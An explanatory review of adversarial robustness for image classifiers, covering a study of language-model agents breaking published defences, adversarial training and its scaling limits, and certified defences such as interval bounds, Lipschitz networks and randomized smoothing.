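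In the March 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe collecting defences from about 612,000 preprints from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and a language model cut those to 1,652 that might propose a defence. After dropping papers without public code, they selected by hand 211 that were certainly defences and differed from one another. Most of these would not run after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, which left 46 papers. Some had several implementations, giving 51 in total. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

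In that version, an attack counted as a success if it brought accuracy below half of the accuracy on clean images. This is a much easier target than the 0% accuracy that many earlier attacks reached. The group also cautions that a success does not definitively break the published defence, since they may have run it with poor settings or in simplified form.

In the final version, published at the ICML conference in 2025, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the real defences. Since both sets contain defences from the literature, much of the gap probably comes from messier code in the real defences rather than better protection.

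The March version shows where the agents got stuck. The best single model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to accept an image and return probabilities in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. Some failures were software problems, because no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow. Others were of kinds already known in 2018. One agent replaced a component that had no gradient with one that returned a number but gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD failed because of gradient masking, the model never found the cause.

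These results are for models from 2025, and several generations have followed, so they don't show the limit of what agents can do. They do qualify the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since five years later a program could do part of the work. Even so, an agent's failure to break a defence is no better evidence of robustness than a failed run of AutoAttack.

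### How much the failures prove

The counts in these studies are not estimates of how many defences fail in general. The nine defences from ICLR 2018 come closest to a complete set, but only for one conference in one year. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, though they published every case they selected. Carlini and colleagues count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective, while their search found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most published defences have therefore probably never been attacked independently by an expert, and the case against them rests on their similarity to the ones that were broken.

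Nicholas Carlini is also an author of every attack study described here except Boytsov's. A single group can repeat its own errors, but this is less of a concern for attacks than for other research because anyone with the classifier can check the results.

So it is reasonable to give a new defence that has no proof and doesn't use adversarial training a low chance of surviving a determined attacker. Zhang and colleagues go further and write that all such defences "end up broken without exception". That is too strong for the whole literature, because many of these defences have never been attacked, but it is close to true of those that experts have examined closely.

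The record of broken defences does not show that robust classification is impossible, because each attack refutes only a particular mechanism. Dividing the logits by 100 revealed that distillation had left the adversarial examples in place, but that is not evidence against a method that would move them further from the original images. The failures are also not independent. "Ensemble everything everywhere" mostly combined older ideas, such as random transformations and averaging many predictions, that had already failed separately. Similarly, the failures of many defences that hide the gradient are closer to repeated evidence against one idea than to evidence against many.

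Adversarial training is the clearest counterexample to the idea that no defence can resist small changes. The attackers who reduced six ICLR defences to between 0% and 9% accuracy could not push it below its reported accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers had tried adversarial training before and wrongly dismissed it, until Mądry and colleagues returned to it with a stronger attack in the training loop. Anyone who had concluded from the failures up to then that defence was impossible would have been wrong about the one approach that later partly worked.

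The failures are evidence that the problem is hard and that people are bad at judging their own solutions to it. The misjudgements are especially striking because defences against small changes to images are relatively easy to test. The limit on the change is a number, every test image has a known label, and a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues argue in their position paper that the field is moving towards problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Image classifiers also become harder to evaluate once attacks leave the norm ball. An attacker who crops, tilts or redraws the picture may have changed its true class, so someone has to decide whether the attack was fair before counting it as a success.

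## Adversarial training: the defence that has held up in part

Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacked images. It changes only the network's weights and adds no detector, filter or random step. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with images made by FGSM. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, and theirs is the version that survived the attacks of 2018.

### The min-max objective

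Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that keep the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the largest loss within the limit, with the weights fixed. The outer part is training, which chooses the weights that minimise the average of these largest losses. If that average were close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the limit.

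One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Run the network on the attacked images and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Throw the attacked images away and start on the next batch. The weights have changed, so the old attacks no longer fit the network.

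Step 4 treats the attack as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss at the point where the maximum occurs. The loss of a typical network has kinks, however, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues admitted both gaps and relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

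The approximation is also why adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust. Suppose PGD finds a change to a CIFAR-10 image with a loss of 0.3, at which the network still gives the true class a probability of 74%. Elsewhere in the norm ball there might be a narrow peak with a loss of 2.5, where the true class gets 8% and some other class must be more probable. The training step uses only the change with a loss of 0.3. The loss PGD finds can never exceed the true maximum, so training reduces a lower bound on that maximum. Even finding the exact maximum for every training image would not guarantee robustness on new images.

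This gap becomes obvious with a weak inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images at large limits, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. Newer one-step methods can still collapse in this way. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one of them, N-FGSM, had 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the largest limit tested. Training with ten-step PGD did little better, at 4.13%.

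### How TRADES splits the loss

A classifier can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may get the clean image wrong already, or it may get the clean image right but have a decision boundary so close that a small change crosses it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced a method called TRADES that handles the two separately:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

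RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack and records any known stronger attack. The TRADES network listed there correctly labels 84.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 53.08% of attacked ones. Its natural error is therefore 15.08% and its measured boundary error is 31.84%, for a total of 46.92%.

In the form now common, the loss for one image is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

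where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$, and $D$ measures how far two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second pushes the boundary away from the image by penalising any permitted change that alters the prediction. A larger $\beta$ buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

The second term of the TRADES loss does not contain the label, so it pulls the clean and attacked predictions together even if the clean prediction is wrong, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. A follow-up called MART therefore treats misclassified images differently. *Auto-ART* (2026) also cites work that found gradient masking in TRADES under certain settings.

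### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Later gains came mostly from more training images and larger networks. The network that currently leads RobustBench comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table shows some of the steps that led to it. All figures are for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (7.9/255 for TRADES), and robust accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench has on record for each network. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, 70 is the depth in layers and 16 is the width multiplier.

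| Year | What was new | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
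| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most neighbouring rows in the table differ in several ways, so they can't show how much each change contributed. The 2020 work includes a cleaner comparison, in which the same architecture reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy without extra photographs. The photographs therefore added about six points of clean accuracy and nearly nine of robust accuracy.

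Extra photographs of the right kind are scarce, so researchers turned to generated images. The best now come from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. In 2021, generated images alone matched the robust accuracy that extra photographs had given a year earlier, although clean accuracy was lower. Two years later, half as many images from a better diffusion model raised robust accuracy by more than four further percentage points.

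Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images from generators of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula of the form

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is what remains with an infinite network and infinite data, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images.

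According to the formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for the number of images it had seen. With the same training budget, a network of 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. The group set the record of 73.71% with a network of about 365 million weights, judging by the sizes they list for shallower versions. This took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, although all these results are for images of only 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

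The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for their record network, so the details of the extrapolation deserve little trust. The estimate also assumes today's methods. But even if the exponent is somewhat off, scale alone won't close the gap with any practical amount of compute.

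### People also fail on some attacked images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the training method is flawed, or that some of the attacked images no longer have a right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The three got about 64% right on average, 25% worse than on the clean originals. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

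The group counted 727 of the images as invalid, meaning they no longer show their labelled class. An image was valid if at least two of four judges (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

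This undermines the benchmark's assumption that changes within the 8/255 limit leave an image's true class intact. Against an ordinary network, the attacker can succeed with changes that look like faint noise. A robust network ignores most such noise, so the attacker has to add meaningful features, and on a tiny picture 8/255 is sometimes enough to turn a horse into something else. A classifier that correctly labels what the altered picture shows is then scored as wrong.

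The close agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weak evidence that the prediction is right. All three people belonged to the research team. The attacks targeted the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would do against changes designed to fool them. The attack would also produce different images for a different classifier, and a different set of those would be invalid. The study does show that 100% is too high a target at this limit, but not how much lower the target should be.

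But invalid images account for only part of the gap. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the network still misclassifies 1,902 valid images.

### The leading results in 2026

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, the network with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy was still first, two years after its publication. The second entry, MeanSparse, modifies that network after training to suppress small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a record, but an adaptive attack using BPDA reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

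The same happened to two other MeanSparse entries. On another CIFAR-10 network, the component raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, where the leading network has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, RobustBench records a rise to 44.78% and then a fall to 42.25% under an adaptive attack. Each time the apparent gain disappeared, leaving about the same robustness that adversarial training had already provided.

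ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, is a harder test, and researchers usually halve the limit to 4/255. The 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study of RobustBench entries, average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues achieved the best large-scale result, apparently still unbeaten in late 2026, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They trained a model of about a billion weights on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 5,000 test images, compared with the previous record of 59.6%.

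They could do this because they trained mostly on 112-by-112-pixel pictures with a one-step attack, and used full-size pictures and three-step PGD only in a short final stage. On a much smaller model, shrinking the pictures cut the computation to a quarter, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. The core of the method dates from 2017. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were also trained with three-step PGD at 4/255.

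### Changes outside the training limit

Adversarial training minimises the loss only inside one norm ball. The handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, held up at every limit up to that value, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. A network can be trained for a larger limit, but the task quickly gets harder. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, the accuracy of a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.95% to 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48% at successively larger limits, while guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

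An attack limited by a different norm can make changes that the network was not trained on. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on ImageNet with an $L_1$ limit of 75, which caps the total size of all changes. Within this limit, an attacker can turn 75 colour values from zero to full brightness, each a change about 64 times the 4/255 limit used in training.

Some robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. The billion-weight model, trained only on $L_\infty$ changes, beat the previous best models of that kind by 14.2 points under $L_2$ attack and 12.9 points under $L_1$ attack. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to the architecture, mainly to how the first layers process the image, helped even more against these unseen attacks than against the kind used in training. The protection against other norms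 is therefore partly a by-product of design and scale, since the training objective doesn't require it.

Shifts, tilts, stickers and crops are even further from the changes usually used in adversarial training. Developers can add any of them to the inner maximisation if they can describe it and search over it, for example by trying every small rotation during training. But the network is then trained only on the changes they chose, and an attacker can use a different one.

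### Lost accuracy and higher cost

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about ten points for models that reach 80% to 83% with ordinary training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with published figures for ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These numbers are rough because the ordinary models had different training recipes and data, and about half of the comparisons had to use a related architecture.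 On CIFAR-100, only ten models had an exact architecture match, and their accuracy was 14.0 points lower on average.

The loss of clean accuracy has become smaller at the top of the CIFAR-10 table. The leading network reaches 93.68%, about one point below the 94.78% of the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison. This comparison understates the loss, since the robust network is far larger and was trained on 300 million additional images. It is still almost six points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.5%.

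Training also takes more computation, because each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one, and Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for whole training runs. The trained network runs as fast as any other of its size, whereas purification and voting over many noisy copies add computation for every image classified.

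### Why it has survived, and why it is not general

Unlike most defences that failed under adaptive attack, an adversarially trained network has no component that an attacker could remove, smooth or average over. Its gradients are ordinary, so PGD and AutoAttack work on it as intended, and an adaptive attacker can add little to them.

Stronger attacks have only slightly reduced the accuracy measured for plain adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD in 2017, and after years of better attacks, the lowest figure RobustBench lists for their defence is 44.04%. For the plain adversarially trained networks near the top of RobustBench's table, accuracy under the best known attack is within a few hundredths of a percentage point of accuracy under AutoAttack. But for an entry that adds a differential-equation block to an adversarially trained network,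 accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under a stronger attack.

Training against the real attack also lowers the loss at the points that PGD would find. The invalid images suggest a wider effect, since an attacker now sometimes has to change what a picture shows to fool the network. This is good evidence that many adversarial examples have gone, though no search can show how many remain.

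Even so, the best CIFAR-10 network fails on more than a quarter of the test images at the perturbation limit used in training, or about a fifth excluding invalid images. An attacker who can choose which image to submit needs only one image on which the network fails. The robustness also depends on choosing the right set of changes before training, but a real attacker chooses afterwards. More data and larger networks have raised the score for a given norm ball, but the defender still has to specify one.

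## Certified defences: proofs that cover small changes to an image

A certificate proves, for one image and one limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of a change, that no change within the limit alters the classifier's label. The largest limit for which the proof works is the image's certified radius.

A wrong label can be certified, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and can certify at a stated limit. Unlike robust accuracy, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, because a proof method can fail on an image that is safe.

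### Checking every case

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes linear, and standard software can quickly check whether a permitted change alters the label. But a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that this checking problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

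Their program, Reluplex, considers the "on" and "off" cases of a unit separately only when it has to. They tried it on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. 300 units have about $10^{90}$ on-off patterns, but considering both cases for about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The running time still rose steeply with the size of the changes covered. Around one test point, a proof for changes up to 0.01 took 6 seconds, and one for changes up to 0.1 took four hours.

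A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs instead of five, and a network that classifies it well has far more than 300 units. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that exact verification of difficult cases is often still infeasible with a reasonable amount of computing. Most certificates for larger networks therefore come from methods that need less computing. These methods are designed to prove only true claims, though they sometimes fail to prove one.

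### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose a network has one input $x$, two ReLU units and a score $s$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x),\qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.3),\qquad s = a-b.$$

It returns "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. At $x = 0.5$ we get $a = 1.0$, $b = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, so the label is "cat". If an attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.05, the calculation goes as follows:

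1. The input lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. So $a$ lies between 0.90 and 1.10, and $b$ between 0.75 and 0.85.
3. The lowest possible score is the lowest $a$ minus the highest $b$, which is $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$. This is positive, so the label is certified.

With a limit of 0.1, the same steps give a lowest score of $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$, so the proof fails even though the label is still safe. For positive inputs the score is $x - 0.3$, which stays positive until the attacker lowers $x$ by 0.2. The proof fails because IBP combines the value of $a$ at $x = 0.4$ with the value of $b$ at $x = 0.6$, and $x$ can't be both. IBP can certify this input only up to about 0.067, a third of the true distance, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

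The usual remedy is to train the network to keep its intervals narrow. Adversarial training uses PGD to estimate the worst-case loss, and this estimate can be too low. IBP training instead reduces an upper bound on that loss. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP gives the best results of its kind despite its loose bounds, but that the trained networks are usually far less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. Newer methods combine the IBP loss with the loss on attacked images to recover some of that accuracy. After tuning old and new methods with equal care, Kaulen and colleagues found that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially when larger changes to the image were allowed.

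### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a score is the most the score can change per unit of distance the input moves. If the score is $s(x)$ and its sign determines the label, no change to the input smaller than $|s(x)|/K$ can alter the label. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the winning class's lead over each of the others, and the smallest of the resulting distances is the certified radius.

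Finding $K$ is the difficult part. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but often a loose one. In the two-neuron network, the first layer can stretch distances by up to a factor of $\sqrt5$ and the second by up to $\sqrt2$, so the bound is about 3.16. This certifies a radius of only $0.2/3.16$, or about 0.063. The true constant is 1, which would give the correct radius of 0.2.

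Designers can avoid most of this loss by building each layer from operations that preserve length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices (which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length), shifts of features to neighbouring positions, and an activation that takes the absolute value of some of its inputs. The whole network has a constant of at most 1, so computing the certificate takes only one ordinary run of the network. The largest version has two billion weights. Earlier networks of this type mostly had fewer than 32 million, and making them bigger helped little.

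### Randomized smoothing

IBP and Lipschitz bounds both require a specially built or trained network. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it treats the classifier as a black box and certifies a vote. Other groups had proposed the idea and proved weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius. For an image $x$ and a noise level $\sigma$, their procedure is:

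1. Make a small number of copies of $x$ (they used 100), and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Classify the copies and note the most common label, say "horse".
3. Make a much larger number of new noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count how many are labelled "horse".
4. From this count, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of "horse" under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
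5. If $p_A$ is above one half, return "horse" with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ because 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28$, or about 0.64 in the $L_2$ norm. If we also have an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's probability, the radius is $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. The simpler formula assumes the worst case, in which all the other votes go to a single class.

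To see why the formula holds, think of the noisy copies of $x$ as a cloud of points. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. The two clouds overlap heavily, so a label that wins most of the first must win a good part of the second. How small could that part be, if all we know is that "horse" wins 90% of the first cloud? The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, which gives the label "horse" to the 90% of the cloud lying furthest back from the direction of the shift. Those points lose the most probability when the cloud moves. The share of "horse" votes is then

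$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

For a change of length 0.4, the share of votes for "horse" is $\Phi(1.28 - 0.8)$, or 68%, so "horse" still wins. At length 0.64, the share falls to 50%. Any other classifier that starts with 90% of votes for "horse" keeps at least as large a share after a change of the same length. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote share alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the classifier might have a flat boundary.

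Nobody can compute the true vote share for a real network, so smoothing estimates it from random samples, and the certificate has a small known chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of a false radius is at most 0.1% per image. If the network labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "horse", the lower bound on the vote share is about 0.90, and the radius is again 0.64. Sampling also limits how large the radius can get. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If 100,000 votes agree, the radius is 1.91. In 2019, certifying one large photograph this way took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network and reports a speed-up of nearly ten times.

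The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a 32 by 32 colour image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical $L_2$ length of 28, over 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. A classifier must be trained to recognise such noisy images, and more noise makes this harder. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.0 allowed larger radii to be certified but cut clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues that no single noise level can do well at both small and large radii, and varies the level from image to image.

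### What exactly is certified

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the underlying network, which may have adversarial examples well inside the certified radius. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) describes experiments on networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. In the median case, an attack succeeded on 90% of the test images that the network had labelled correctly. Each of these images was then tested with 2,000 random changes, drawn from a ball with twice the radius of the successful attack. In the median case, the random changes caused an error on only 0.17% of these images.

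Passing a random noise test is weak evidence of robustness unless the noise is far larger than the attack. In the formula, the certified radius depends on $\sigma$, which is very small when noise of twice the attack's length is spread over 3,072 values. Even if all 2,000 votes agreed, the certified radius would be only about a tenth of the attack's length.

Small departures from the procedure can also invalidate the proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers systems that discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and the classifier labels 90% of the rest "horse", only 9% of all copies have been labelled "horse". Putting 0.9 into the formula ignores the discarded copies, whose share may change as the image changes. In a one-dimensional example, this gives a radius of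 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.1. For a published filter, Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside radii calculated this way. Counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid again, usually with a smaller radius.

### Why the guarantee shrinks for $L_\infty$ limits

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an $L_2$ ball, but attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are usually limited in $L_\infty$ norm. Changing each of an image's $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ gives a change of $L_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Without further information, a certified $L_2$ radius of $R$ therefore covers all $L_\infty$ changes only up to size $R/\sqrt d$.

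The radius of 0.64 corresponds to a change of about 3/255 per value on a 32 by 32 colour image. On a 224 by 224 image, it corresponds to about 0.4/255, which is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Covering the limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a radius of 1.74. With a vote share of 90%, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.36, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Covering 4/255 on ImageNet with the same vote share would require a standard deviation of about 4.7.

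Two results from 2020 suggest that a different type of noise would not help. In "Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness", Aounon Kumar and colleagues studied a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel value. They proved that the largest $L_\infty$ radius these distributions can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$, the rate Gaussian noise already achieves. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed $L_\infty$ radius for every possible classifier must have a standard deviation that grows with $\sqrt d$ on nearly all pixels, so in a large enough image the noise obscures the content.

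The 2019 paper offers a partial answer, which is that larger images can tolerate more noise because a classifier can average neighbouring pixels. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 16, and averaging the block divides the noise by 4. So $\sigma$ can be four times as large, and so can $R$. But $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large, so higher resolution need not weaken the $L_\infty$ guarantee, though it doesn't improve it. The 2020 theorems also apply only to proofs based solely on the votes, so their limits need not hold for a method that uses the network's internal workings.

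### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best recent smoothing results come from adding a denoiser. The system adds noise to the image, removes most of it in one step with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately and returns slightly odd images. They trained the classifier on the hardest of these to classify, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose from 68% to 74%. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% in 2019.

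The table converts each $L_2$ radius into the $L_\infty$ change it is guaranteed to cover, so that it can be compared with the limits researchers usually use to test attacks, which are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Method | $L_2$ radius | $L_\infty$ change covered | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.6/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
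| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.9/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 29% | 68% |

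None of these radii reaches the usual attack limits, at which the best adversarially trained networks are still over 70% accurate against known attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to $L_2$ certificates, because they also cover changes that an $L_\infty$ limit forbids, such as a large change to a single pixel value. IBP training is designed for $L_\infty$ limits, but it reduces clean accuracy much more.

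On ImageNet, smoothing has much higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz network at the same radius. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested certification on only 100 images, so their 64% has a standard error of about 5 points, and each certificate required running the network on 10,000 noisy copies of the image. The Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues needs only one run per image, and sampling error can't invalidate its certificates. The smoothing result on CIFAR-10 comes from a comparison in which all smoothing methods used the same fairly old network, so it may not be the highest on record.

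### Does a certificate make a system secure?

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) mainly argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is correct. Researchers testing a classifier know the true class and start from a clean image, but a deployed system has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a horse by an $L_2$ length of 1.5, and the smoothed classifier now labels it "dog" with a vote share of 90%. The system will certify "dog" with a radius of 0.64, which is a valid certificate for the wrong label.

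Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who can see the radius knows not to search inside it and can take longer steps. The researchers therefore recommend showing certificates only to people the operator trusts. Attackers can also choose changes that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a rotation or a change measured in another norm. Today's radii are often so small that a change can exceed them and still be invisible. Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", in which people hear "guarantee" and drop other precautions.

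Defenders of certification have a good reply to the main point. If the system certifies "dog" with a radius of 0.64, it also labels every image within 0.64 of the received one "dog". If the attacker changed the original by less than 0.64, those images include the original, so the classifier would have called it "dog" too. If that label is wrong, the attacker did not cause the error. A certified adversarial example can arise only if the attacker went beyond the certified radius. The position paper acknowledges that the label can't change if the attacker is known to stay within the limit.

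Certified accuracy is therefore relevant to security. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 64% at a radius of 1.0, no attacker who stays within that radius can reduce its accuracy below 64% on images like those tested, apart from sampling error. Cullen and colleagues mention a related objection that any improvement is still worth having. They answer that a false sense of security may do more harm than the improvement does good, but that depends on how people react to certificates, which they did not measure.

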